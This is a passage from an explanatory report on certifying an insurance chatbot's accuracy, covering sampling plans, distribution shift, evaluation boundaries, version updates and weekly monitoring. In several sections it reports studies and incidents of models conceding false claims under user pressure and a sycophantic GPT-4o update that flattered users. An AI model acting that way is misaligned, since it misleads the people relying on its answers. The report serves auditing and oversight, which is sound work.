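1. how the system's inputs arise in practice, and where people will use it
2. the technical conditions that an input must meet, such as the resolution of a photograph
3. a sampling plan, which explains how to draw independent examples from the domain

An informed reader could use the first two parts to decide whether the system is meant for a particular case. Interpreting a score or repeating the test requires the sampling plan, because the plan defines the reference distribution, the population the score applies to.

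For the insurance chatbot, the first part might describe customers with individual policies who type questions into the insurer's website. The second might require that they write in English and be logged in, so that the chatbot knows which policy they hold. The sampling plan might be to draw 2,000 questions at random from the past year's conversations, with at most one per customer, and to replay each with the messages that led up to it. If the chatbot is new and has no past conversations, the laboratory could start from recordings of helpline calls, though people may ask a chatbot things they would be embarrassed to ask a person.

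People can disagree about what a phrase like "individual policies" covers. To address this, Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a test from product liability law, which asks what an average consumer would expect. They define the domain as whatever reasonably informed users, taken together, would understand the description to mean.

The minimum performance requirements come from the system's purpose, the law and an analysis of the possible consequences of its errors. The chatbot's 2% limit would be one such requirement, and a stricter limit for questions about emergency treatment abroad could be another.

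The statistical test has the same effect as a guard band. If the requirement is 90% accuracy and the permitted risk of a false pass is 5%, 94 right answers out of 100 are too few to pass, but 188 out of 200, the same 94%, are enough.

In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues often found that the data did not match the domain. For example, developers had trained and tested a system on data from German-speaking countries but meant to sell it across Europe. Others had used image filters to imitate difficult operating conditions instead of collecting pictures taken in those conditions.

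Nessler said that only a precise domain and a test on it separate a trustworthy system from a carelessly assembled one. Schweighofer and colleagues, including Nessler, now call it an illusion that performance tests alone could show that a system is trustworthy, and their audits also cover data collection, development and monitoring. Their method was not part of an accredited certification scheme when they published it.

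### What "80% accurate" means

Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate the sampling plan with a system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts. Of the parts that the factory makes, 80% are blue and 20% are red. One tester picks parts at random from production, and another picks equal numbers of each colour. Two invented detectors show the difference:

| Detector | Accuracy on blue parts | Accuracy on red parts | Score on a random sample | Score on equal numbers |
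|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless on red | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Weaker on red | 100% | 60% | 92% | 80% |

Both detectors could truthfully be labelled "80% accurate", although one of them gets every red part wrong. If the sample had equal numbers, a buyer could infer that a detector scoring 80% gets at least 60% of the red parts right. But equal numbers give red parts too much weight for a factory that rarely makes them.

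A tester who knows each colour's share of production can report both the accuracy for each colour and the overall accuracy. The tester samples equal numbers of the two colours, measures the accuracy for each, and averages the results weighted by production share.

### When customers ask different questions

Suppose that 90% of the questions customers ask the insurance chatbot are routine, such as the deadline for a claim, and that 1% of its answers to these are false. The other 10% concern exclusions, the treatments and circumstances that a policy does not cover, and 6% of those answers are false. It is plausible that exclusions would be harder. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), which collects American coverage rules and guidance, notes that even experts find such rules difficult to apply to particular cases. The overall falsehood rate is

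0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%,

which is within the 2% limit. If the mix changes to 60% routine questions and 40% about exclusions, the rate becomes

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.0%.

The chatbot is as good as before at each kind of question, but it no longer meets the requirement. It crosses the limit when questions about exclusions reach 20% of the total. This could happen because the insurer improved something else. If it put claim deadlines on every customer's account page, fewer people would ask the chatbot about them, and the remaining questions would be harder on average.

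A changed mix is one form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the questions tested and the questions asked in use. Customers may also start asking kinds of question that the test did not contain. If the insurer begins to sell dental cover, for instance, the old results contain no falsehood rate for dental questions to put into the formula. If 5% of questions were of an untested kind, the overall rate could range from 1.4%, if none of the new answers were false, to 6.4%, if all of them were.

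The chatbot could decline such questions. *OffTopicEval* (2025) includes a health insurance bot instructed to give a fixed refusal to any question outside coverage, deductibles and claims. A bot may still answer despite such an instruction. Schweighofer and colleagues require developers to define the out-of-scope situations they expect and to test whether the system recognises samples of each. The laboratory testing the chatbot could do the same with questions about dental cover, pet insurance and tax.

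Facts can also change while the questions stay the same. When the insurer cut physiotherapy from twelve sessions to nine, the answer "twelve" became false, but customers had no reason to word their questions differently. Such a change can affect a whole country. The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* mentions that long-standing American health insurance subsidies expired at the start of 2026. A chatbot tested in December 2025 could have given correct answers about them that were wrong a few weeks later.

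### How much falsehood rates vary

The rates of 1% and 6% are invented, but differences of that size, and much larger ones, are common in published tests.

Language has some of the largest effects. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model that checked claims against the correct evidence was right 80% of the time in English and 18% in Romanian. Machine translation of the Romanian into English raised this to 51%, so an insurer can't assume that an English result will still hold when a translator is added. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic and found consistently more hallucinations in languages with less training text, especially Icelandic. The worst model, which was very small, hallucinated in up to 60% of its answers. *Do LLM hallucination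 detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) also reports a sharp fall in factual accuracy outside the major languages, but automatic hallucination detectors often lost much less accuracy. A laboratory might therefore be able to measure the problem in languages where the chatbot does badly.

How often a model hallucinates on one topic compared with another depends on the tools it has. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models to cite a source for every factual claim and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated 86% of its claims about medical guidelines and 45% of its claims about legal cases. With search, the figures were 29% and 33%, so its results for medicine went from much worse than for law to slightly better. These rates come from deliberately difficult questions, and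 an unsupported claim can still be true, but the reversal is a good reason not to assume that a topic's result in one configuration applies to another.

A test result also depends on who writes the questions. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models did this, using two sets of prompts from Stack Overflow and two sets written by a language model. Invented packages made up 2.3% and 3.1% of package mentions with the Stack Overflow prompts, and 4.8% and 5.4% with the synthetic ones. If the same were true of insurance, a laboratory that had an AI model write its questions could fail a chatbot that would have passed on customers' own questions. It could also pass a chatbot that would have failed on real users' questions, since a model may write clearer questions than, for example, a worried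 patient does. *HalluScore* (2026), a test in Arabic, found that confusing questions and questions with false premises caused factual errors in every model it examined.

Conversation length has a less consistent effect. Fan and colleagues found that hallucinations became more common over three turns where claims needed citations, partly because models repeated their earlier mistakes. In coding they became rarer, as the requests became narrower. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) found that 12 of 13 models gave less factual answers in longer conversations than to single questions, nine of them significantly so. But only three models hallucinated significantly more, so the clearer effect seems to be that models leave out more of the facts. A test that asks one question at a time would miss both effects, a limitation that *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) also points out.

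Customers may also argue with a model's answers. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions and then insisted on a wrong answer for three turns. With reasoning switched off, the models ended up agreeing in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts, but in 29.7% of those about logic puzzles where refuting the wrong answer meant combining many clues. Most of these concessions came from models that couldn't reliably solve the puzzle. When two of the models ran with maximum reasoning, their concessions on the hard puzzles fell to zero. In insurance, a claim deadline is like the easily checked facts, while an exclusion that depends on several clauses is more like the puzzles. The certificate's scope would therefore have to specify the reasoning setting, since an insurer could turn it down to save money.

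Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, applied more pressure. They had a language model play a mistaken user who brought up a new argument at every turn, for up to 25 turns. For 100 questions with a false premise, these are the shares in which each commercial model had asserted the falsehood:

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
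| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

For each model, the figures include two to eight questions on which the model failed to state the correct position at the start. DeepSeek and Gemini look equally firm after five turns but very different after ten, so even a comparison between models depends on when the tester stops.

Few customers will argue with an insurer's chatbot for 25 turns, but some will certainly argue, because someone who needs an operation wants to hear that the policy covers it. If one customer in twenty disputes a correct answer about an exclusion, and the chatbot backs down 30% of the time, 1.5% of all conversations will end with a false answer for this reason alone. The sampling plan should include such disputes at roughly the rate they occur in use. A list of single questions can't include them,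 because a dispute takes more than one turn.

### Detecting a shift

The simplest way to detect a changed mix is to sort customers' questions into the categories used in the test and count them. Suppose 10% of the test questions concerned exclusions, and 130 of last week's 1,000 questions did. A chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, shows that chance alone would produce a difference this large in only about one week in several hundred. The mix has almost certainly changed, but the change hardly matters yet, because the falsehood rate has risen only from 1.5% to 1.65%. With a million questions, the chi-square test would detect differences far too small to matter. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore recommend following up a detected shift by checking the system's performance on a fresh sample with known answers.

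Counting also misses changes within a category. Customers might stop asking about cosmetic surgery and start asking about a new weight-loss drug, while questions about exclusions stay at 10%. To detect this, an auditor can use a neural network to turn each question into a list of numbers that represents its content, then check whether the numbers for last week's questions differ from those for the test questions. This can detect changes that nobody had a category for, but it may also pick up harmless ones, such as customers writing shorter messages.

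Schweighofer and colleagues give a mathematical reason for watching the questions when nobody can check the answers. If the correct answers stay the same, the change in a system's error rate cannot exceed the total variation distance between the old and new populations:

|old error rate − new error rate| ≤ *d*(old, new).

For categories, this distance is half the sum of the changes in their shares. When the chatbot's mix goes from 90 and 10 to 60 and 40, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3, if nothing changes within the categories. The falsehood rate can therefore rise by at most 30 percentage points, though it actually rises by 1.5. The bound is far too loose for a 2% limit because it has to cover a chatbot that is always right on one kind of question and always wrong on the other. It guarantees a rise of no more than half a point only if the shares move by no more than half a point. Knowing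 the falsehood rate in each category is much more useful.

The bound also does not account for changes in the facts. The questions about physiotherapy were the same before and after the cut to nine sessions, so the distance was zero, but the error rate still rose. To detect such changes, someone has to monitor the policy documents instead of the questions.

There is some evidence that models perform worse when ordinary use shifts. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that a deployed model tended to do worse the further users' prompts were from the data used to train it to follow instructions. The researchers had few collections of real prompts that recorded who wrote them and when, but an insurer has these records for its own chatbot.

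### Reweighting old results

If the mix is all that has changed, the laboratory can often update the result without asking new questions. It weights each old answer by its category's share in use divided by that category's share in the test. Suppose the test had 1,800 routine answers, 18 of them false, and 200 answers about exclusions, 12 of them false. For the new mix, each routine answer gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and each answer about an exclusion gets 0.4/0.1, or 4. The 30 false answers then count as 12 + 48 = 60, and 60 out of 2,000 is 3.0%, as before.

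The new figure is much less certain, because it depends heavily on only 200 answers. Its standard error is 0.69 percentage points, compared with 0.27 for the original result. A laboratory that expects the mix to change should therefore test equal numbers from each category, like the tester with the red and blue parts:

| Answers tested | Standard error for the 90/10 mix | Standard error for the 60/40 mix |
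|---|---|---|
| 1,800 routine, 200 on exclusions | 0.27 points | 0.69 points |
| 1,000 of each | 0.29 points | 0.35 points |

Testing equal numbers of questions from each category barely reduces precision under the original mix and halves the uncertainty under the new one. The certificate could then give the rate for each category and state that the chatbot would reach the limit if exclusions made up 20% of questions.

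*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) applies the same idea to individual prompts. It uses neural networks to estimate how likely each prompt is in an old test and in a new one, then reweights the old results to predict the new score. The method relies on the fact that, for a fixed model and scoring method, expected performance depends only on which prompts the model receives.

Reweighting fails if either of those conditions is broken. An update to the model breaks the first, and a change in the policy breaks the second because it changes the answer key. Even if both conditions hold, reweighting fails for new kinds of question because the laboratory never collected answers to them. Category weights can also mislead if the questions within a category become harder. For example, the new questions about weight-loss drugs may have a falsehood rate of 15%, but the formula will still use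 6%.

### The boundary around a finding

A description of the questions is not enough to define what a certificate covers, because the same questions can reach a different system. Kalkar and colleagues propose that every independent evaluation have an "evaluation boundary" and that its findings apply only inside it. The record should specify:

- the system or service, with its version, components and important connections to other systems
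- its purpose, permitted and excluded uses, and operating environment
- its users and operators, the people it may affect, and which decisions humans make
- the data and outside tools that influence its results
- the controls and human oversight that the finding takes into account
- whatever the evaluators left out, and how this limits their conclusion

For the insurance chatbot, the components would include the language model, the document search and the benefits summary. The excluded uses might be medical advice and questions about other companies' policies. If the laboratory tested only the website version, the record would state that nobody had tested the telephone version.

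Kalkar and colleagues would attach findings to a defined service or decision process, not to a developer, a family of models or a brand. A finding also should not transfer automatically to another workplace, customer base or country, because a system's performance and risks depend on how and where people use it. The results for law and medicine reversed when Opus 4.5 gained web search, and concessions disappeared when Yang and colleagues increased the reasoning. Both findings support this rule.

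The rule could be expensive if twenty insurers rent the same chatbot and each has to pay for a complete test. But the word "automatically" allows some exceptions. A second insurer might reuse the results for general questions, such as what a deductible is, if it shows that its system answers them in the same way. It would still need its own test for questions that depend on its policies and documents.

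The boundary and TÜV Austria's definition of the domain complement each other. Kalkar and colleagues pay more attention to who relies on the answers and what happens to them, but their list doesn't include a sampling plan. Without one, a reader would know which chatbot the 1.5% figure was for, but not which mix of questions it was based on.

### General assistants

All of this assumes that someone can describe the questions in advance. People ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT about anything, in any language, and next month they will ask about things that haven't happened yet. If no population of questions exists, there is nothing to sample, and "2% false" has no meaning. This is the strongest objection to certifying such an assistant, and Schweighofer and colleagues partly concede it by limiting their method to systems with a specific intended use and leaving models without one to future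 work.

One response is to certify only services built on the assistant, as Kalkar and colleagues would. This keeps the figures meaningful but leaves out a lot of use. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), people send ChatGPT between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages about health insurance every week. A certificate for one insurer's chatbot would not cover these messages.

However, the same figures weaken the objection. OpenAI could count these messages because it had sorted its anonymised logs by topic. It describes them as questions about comparing plans, prices, claims and billing, eligibility and coverage. Nobody could have listed the questions in advance, but a laboratory could draw a random sample of them from the logs. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) did this on a small scale with 400 real conversations. It found hallucinations in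 31% of 800 exchanges, and in 60% of those about dates, times and calendars.

Sampling real conversations is difficult because the developer holds the logs and has an interest in which conversations the laboratory sees, and users may not want strangers to read about their illnesses. Questions about health insurance are also rare. By OpenAI's figures, health accounts for about 5% of messages, or billions a week, and a random sample of 10,000 messages from all topics would contain at most about one question on health insurance, so the laboratory would have to sample within that topic. Many of the questions would also lack a checkable answer, because the assistant usually hasn't seen the user's policy. The laboratory should separate users who supplied their policy from those who didn't, since for the second group the truthful answer is often that it depends on the plan.

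Sampling within topics gives a separate falsehood rate for each, which seems much more useful than a single figure for the whole assistant. A single figure would mostly reflect the most common uses, just as the random sample of metal parts mostly reflected blue ones. But separate rates require more testing and give an assistant more chances to pass by luck. Suppose an assistant whose true falsehood rate is exactly 2% in each of 20 topics takes 20 tests, each with a 5% risk of a false pass. It has a 64% chance of passing at least one, and its maker could advertise that topic. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. This would lower the risk to 0.25% per topic, but even an assistant that made no mistakes would then need 297 answers per topic to pass, instead of 149. Dividing the topics further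 by language would soon make the test too expensive, so a certificate would have to cover only a few topics.

Worst-case testing does not require a defined population of questions. Testers search for any question, or any way of pressing the point, that makes an assistant state a falsehood, rather than estimating how often it is wrong in ordinary use. In *SPINE*, a search of this kind, models gave in to a simulated user considerably more often when it adapted to their replies than when it followed a prewritten script. Such a search can reveal serious weaknesses that a random sample would miss. Because the testers chose difficult questions, however, the results, including the 97% for Gemini, do not show how often an ordinary user will encounter falsehoods.

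A search that finds no falsehoods also doesn't prove that there are none. Testers of ordinary software can measure how much of the program their tests have run, but *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that AI systems have no meaningful equivalent. A certifier could honestly state that a named team searched for a stated number of hours, with stated methods, and found a certain number of falsehoods. For topics where one wrong answer could deprive someone of treatment, it would be sensible to print that statement next to the falsehood rate, as long as nobody averages the search result with the rate.

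## Version updates, drift and surveillance after certification

An evaluation boundary identifies the version of the chatbot that the laboratory tested. A model number is enough to do this permanently for a kettle, because a kettle doesn't become a different model after it is sold. The insurance chatbot can change between two questions from the same customer, and some of its parts belong to companies that may not know about the certificate.

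### What exactly was certified

Customers see one chatbot, but its answers depend on at least five things.

| Part of the chatbot | Who can change it | A change that could produce false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a language model learned in training | AI developer | A new version guesses where the old one declined |
| System prompt, the standing instructions | Insurer | A request for shorter replies makes the chatbot leave out conditions |
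| Documents it searches | Insurer | Somebody replaces the current benefits summary with an old one |
| Settings, such as temperature and reasoning | Either | Somebody turns the reasoning down to save money |
| Serving software and hardware | AI developer or cloud company | A fault garbles some of the replies |

The certificate has to permit some changes to the chatbot and even require a few. If it covered only the exact combination that the laboratory tested, it would lapse whenever the insurer corrected a spelling mistake in the system prompt. And when the insurer cut physiotherapy from twelve sessions to nine, the chatbot needed a new benefits summary to stay truthful. But the certificate can't permit every change, because it would soon apply to a system nobody had tested.

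Car regulators have a similar problem. In Europe and many other places, a new car model needs type approval, in which an authority approves the design after tests on one or more representative cars. The authority also checks that the factory can keep building cars that match the approved type, and checks again during production. Regulators call these checks conformity of production. A manufacturer that redesigns the brakes may need to extend its approval. If the factory fits the approved brakes badly, the design is still approved but the cars don't conform to it.

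After certification, a chatbot's design can change or a fault can develop in how it runs. Replacing the language model is like changing the design of an approved car. A server fault that garbles one reply in ten is like badly fitted brakes on a car whose design hasn't changed. A laboratory could test its own copy of the approved version for years without finding the server fault.

Many cars now receive software updates over the air, so UN Regulation 156 requires their manufacturers to have an audited system for managing updates. It also provides for an identification number that an inspector can read from the car and match to the approved software. The chatbot's certificate could list the version of the language model, the settings, and a hash of the system prompt and of each document. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. The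 insurer could show a single number for the whole list under every reply.

### Services that changed under the same name

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT. When asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 reasoned step by step in March, as instructed, and its answers averaged 638 characters, but in June it skipped the reasoning and its answers averaged about four characters.

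The first version of the paper reported a far steeper fall for GPT-4, from 97.6% to 2.4%, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated those figures. That test used 500 numbers, all prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor also tested 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so GPT-4's behaviour had changed but there was no evidence that it had lost any ability. Chen and colleagues then added their own composites, which produced the 84.0%. The March version did better on these than on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, probably because theirs left out numbers with small factors, such as even numbers.

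The distinction between behaviour and ability doesn't help customers much, because they only receive the behaviour. Surveillance checks could repeat the flaw in the original test. For example, if the right answer in a weekly check were always "yes, your policy covers that", a chatbot that had started saying yes to everything would get full marks.

A certifier may also get very little notice of a change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o began on 24 April 2025 and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI had expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, trying to please users by, for instance, validating their doubts or urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next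 day, which took about 24 hours. Its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but no test before launch tracked sycophancy. In the year since GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name.

Answers can deteriorate even when nobody intends a change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three faults overlapped on the servers for Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. One misrouted requests, affecting 16% of those to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Another corrupted the output of three models for four to nine days. The third, a compiler bug, affected a smaller model for almost two weeks. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations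 missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a fault hit 16% of the insurance chatbot's answers and raised the falsehood rate among those answers from 1.5% to 11%, the overall rate would double to 3%.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more changes, in spring 2026, that made its coding product worse but did not affect the interface through which other companies rent its models. A certificate for the model alone would have stayed valid throughout. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort to cut waiting times, and it reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour, but the change cleared it at every turn, which made Claude forgetful until a fix on 10 April. The third change added a line to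 the system prompt asking for final responses of at most 100 words unless the task needed more. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop.

User complaints helped expose all of these faults at OpenAI and Anthropic. An insurer's customers would help less, since they rarely recognise a false answer about their cover.

### Checking that the tested system is the one answering

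The insurer may know little more than its customers about the model it rents. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) states that users of rented models have "little to no visibility" into what runs behind the interface. A company that resells access to a model can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper one.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to detect this with 200 ordinary requests, provided that the auditor has a copy of the model the company claims to serve. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. The auditor can therefore run the copy over each reply and calculate how surprising the reply is:

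*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²)

For each token in the reply, *s* is the surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability the copy gave that token), *H* is the expected surprise at that point under the copy's probabilities, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. Replies from the claimed model should mostly score near zero. A different model will sometimes produce tokens to which the copy gives a very low probability, which raises the score.

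Honest companies also use different temperatures and other settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. So the auditor first finds the temperature at which the 200 scores balance around zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. The auditor flags the service if this count is higher than any of a range of legitimate settings would normally produce.

Across 26 honest services, the method raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model answered one request in ten, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its worst result was in a case that would matter a great deal to a certifier. It had no power to detect substitution in one request in ten when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform and giving replies of ordinary length.

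Many AI developers don't release their weights, so an auditor would have no copy to run. *KBF* (2026) instead compares a reseller's service with the developer's official one. The comparison can expose a dishonest reseller, but if the developer has updated the official model, the two services may match each other and still differ from the certified version.

Version numbers and hashes would reveal a single changed word in the system prompt, but during a fault like those of 2025, every garbled reply could still carry the correct version number. The scheme therefore needs both records of what is supposed to be running and samples of the system's actual replies.

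### Three ways to handle a change

The FDA, the American drug and device regulator, traditionally evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This suits an artificial hip better than software. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, lets the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan has three parts:

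1. a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria set in advance
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. Releasing a change that fails one of the plan's criteria would deviate from the plan, which could make the device illegal to sell.

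Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and that the researchers could not say why. An insurer would find the first part of such a plan particularly difficult, since it can't describe what its AI developer will do to the next model, but it could still describe the test any new model would have to pass.

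Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system has to undergo a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The Commission's *Recital 128* page describes this as a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change of purpose. A system that continues to learn in use does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider planned and had assessed at the start.

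It can be hard to tell whether an update is substantial. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a recruitment tool whose vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, significantly changing the tool's accuracy. Whether this is substantial depends partly on which changes the original assessment anticipated, so the vendor has a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment. In another example, a hospital uses four AI systems that pass results to one another. One vendor recalibrates its risk score, which makes that system more accurate but may disrupt the alarms of another system that hasn't changed. The same could happen inside the chatbot if a better search tool returned longer passages that the language model handled less well.

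The Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases in June 2026. An insurance chatbot that only explains cover would probably not be high-risk under the Act anyway.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, gives the certifier a larger role. Each certificate names an exact version. A developer that changes the product writes an impact analysis, which lists the changes and explains how each affects the evidence behind the certificate. If the certification body agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version. Major changes require a new evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse earlier results that still apply. Under this procedure, known as assurance continuity, extending a certificate does not show that anyone has tested the product against attacks discovered since the original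 evaluation.

Impact analysis works best when engineers can trace what a change will affect, and nobody can do this reliably for a language model, as the line about 100 words showed. The chatbot's scheme should therefore borrow the certifier's control over versions from Common Criteria and the acceptance criteria from the FDA, but the decision on each change should depend mainly on tests of the chatbot's answers.

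| Change | Example | What the scheme could require |
|---|---|---|
| Updated facts | The benefits summary now lists nine sessions | New answer key entries and a test of the affected questions |
| New prompt or setting | Shorter replies | A paired test before release |
| New language model | The AI developer retires the old version | A paired test and a full test against the 2% limit |
| New purpose | Dental cover, or a telephone version | Certification of the new scope |
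| Urgent repair | Blocking a dangerous answer | Immediate release, with a paired test within a week |

### A paired test for each update

In a paired test, the laboratory gives the old and new versions the same questions. Suppose it asks 2,000 questions and both versions answer all of them. The old version gives 28 false answers and the new one gives 42, so the falsehood rate rises from 1.4% to 2.1%.

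If these results came from two separate sets of questions, the difference of 0.7 percentage points would have a standard error of 0.41 points and could easily be luck. Because the questions were the same, the laboratory can also see which ones changed:

| | New version true | New version false |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version true** | 1,950 | 22 |
| **Old version false** | 8 | 20 |

The 1,970 questions on which both versions were right or both were wrong don't show which is better. On the other 30, the new version was wrong 22 times and the old version 8 times. If the versions were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss, and 22 or more heads in 30 tosses happen only 0.8% of the time. The update has almost certainly made the chatbot worse. Comparing the versions question by question also cuts the standard error of the difference by a third, to 0.27 points, with no extra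 questions.

Pairing the old and new versions' answers to each question can also reduce the amount of marking. Chen and colleagues measured how often two versions of a model gave different final answers to the same question. If an update changes the substance of only 50 of the chatbot's 2,000 answers, specialists can concentrate on those 50.

The laboratory should compare each update with the version originally certified, not only with the one before it. Otherwise, an insurer whose updates may each add 0.2 percentage points to the falsehood rate could go from 1.4% to 2.4% in five updates without failing a comparison. The FDA has a similar safeguard for manufacturers who seek clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an older one. If the older device had a change control plan, manufacturers must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the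 plan.

Developers retire old models, so the original version may no longer be available. The laboratory can still use the answers it stored from that version if it marks them again with the current answer key and leaves out questions whose right answer has changed.

### From yearly audits to weekly samples

Certificates for management systems usually last three years. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the first surveillance audit must take place within a year of the certification decision, with at least one audit per calendar year after that and a full reassessment before the certificate expires. For products and services, ISO/IEC 17065 leaves the interval to the certification scheme.

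AI models can change much faster than a three-year certification cycle. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on 16 April. If a new version came out every two to three months, 12 to 18 would appear before a three-year certificate expired. Kalkar and colleagues warn that one-off checks become outdated, and propose that evaluators review a finding whenever the developer deploys an updated model. Lawmakers have so far preferred fixed intervals. Illinois will require yearly audits of large AI developers from 2028, and a bill in Congress proposes an assessment every six months. Both measures address catastrophic risks.

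ILAC-G24, a joint guide from ILAC and OIML, describes flexible ways for laboratories to decide when to recalibrate their instruments. With the "staircase" method, a laboratory lengthens the interval if an instrument was still well within its permitted error at the last calibration, and shortens it if not. This is sensible for a thermometer that drifts a little every year, but riskier for a chatbot, because two years of good results are poor evidence about a model released yesterday. The guide also covers checking an instrument in service between calibrations, which suits a chatbot better.

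A control chart is one way to detect drift. The physicist Walter Shewhart devised it in 1924 for factories that made telephone equipment. An inspector takes regular samples, plots the number of defects in each, and investigates when a number is further from the average than chance would normally explain.

Suppose the certifier samples 500 of the insurance chatbot's factual answers every week and has them checked for accuracy. At the usual falsehood rate of 1.5%, the average week has 7.5 false answers, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.015 × 0.985) = 2.7. The alarm threshold is conventionally three standard deviations above the average, or 15.7 in this case, so 16 or more false answers in a week trigger the alarm.

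If an update doubles the falsehood rate to 3%, the weekly sample will contain 15 false answers on average, and the chance of at least 16, enough to trigger the alarm, is 43%. The mean delay before the alarm is 1/0.43, or about 2.3 weekly samples, and there is about a 10% chance of no alarm in the first four weeks. With a yearly audit, the fault would last six months on average and could last a year. If the chatbot gives 10,000 factual answers a week, the fault would produce an average of about 350 extra false answers with weekly sampling and 3,900 with a yearly audit.

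Smaller changes take longer to detect:

| True falsehood rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Mean wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (no change) | 0.4% | About 4½ years |
| 2.0% | 5% | 21 weeks |
| 2.5% | 19% | 5 weeks |
| 3.0% | 43% | 2.3 weeks |
| 4.0% | 85% | 1.2 weeks |

The chart is therefore poor at detecting a gradual rise in a chatbot's rate of false answers to the 2% limit. Four weeks with 12, 14, 13 and 15 false answers would not trigger an alarm, although 54 false answers in 2,000 is far more than chance would produce at a rate of 1.5%. The certifier could add a cumulative sum chart, which adds up each week's excess over a reference value and so responds to a run of moderately bad weeks.

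Answers that draw on the same faulty document will make the weekly counts vary more than this, so the certifier should base the alarm threshold on the variation it has observed. Even a basic chart would improve on common practice. Schweighofer and colleagues list missing controls for drift among the pitfalls they often met in their audits.

### Drift in the judge and the answer key

An alarm shows that the laboratory is recording more false answers, but the chatbot may not be the cause. Suppose the company behind the AI judge updates it, and its specificity falls from 99.5% to 98%. The judge will then wrongly mark another 1.5% or so of all answers as false, and the chart will look much as if the chatbot's falsehood rate had doubled.

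A judge can also drift toward missing more falsehoods. If it used to catch 90% of falsehoods and now catches 45%, the chatbot's falsehood rate could double without any change in the number caught.

Laboratories guard against this with a check standard, a stable object that they measure repeatedly. A laboratory might weigh the same steel weight every morning, for example. If the reading changes, the scales are the likely cause. For the judge, the check standard could be the 1,000 true and 100 false answers that specialists originally used to measure its errors. In the first example, the judge's false alarms on this set would rise from 5 to about 20. In the second, the number of falsehoods it caught would fall from 90 to 45. The laboratory should run this check every week and keep a separate chart for it.

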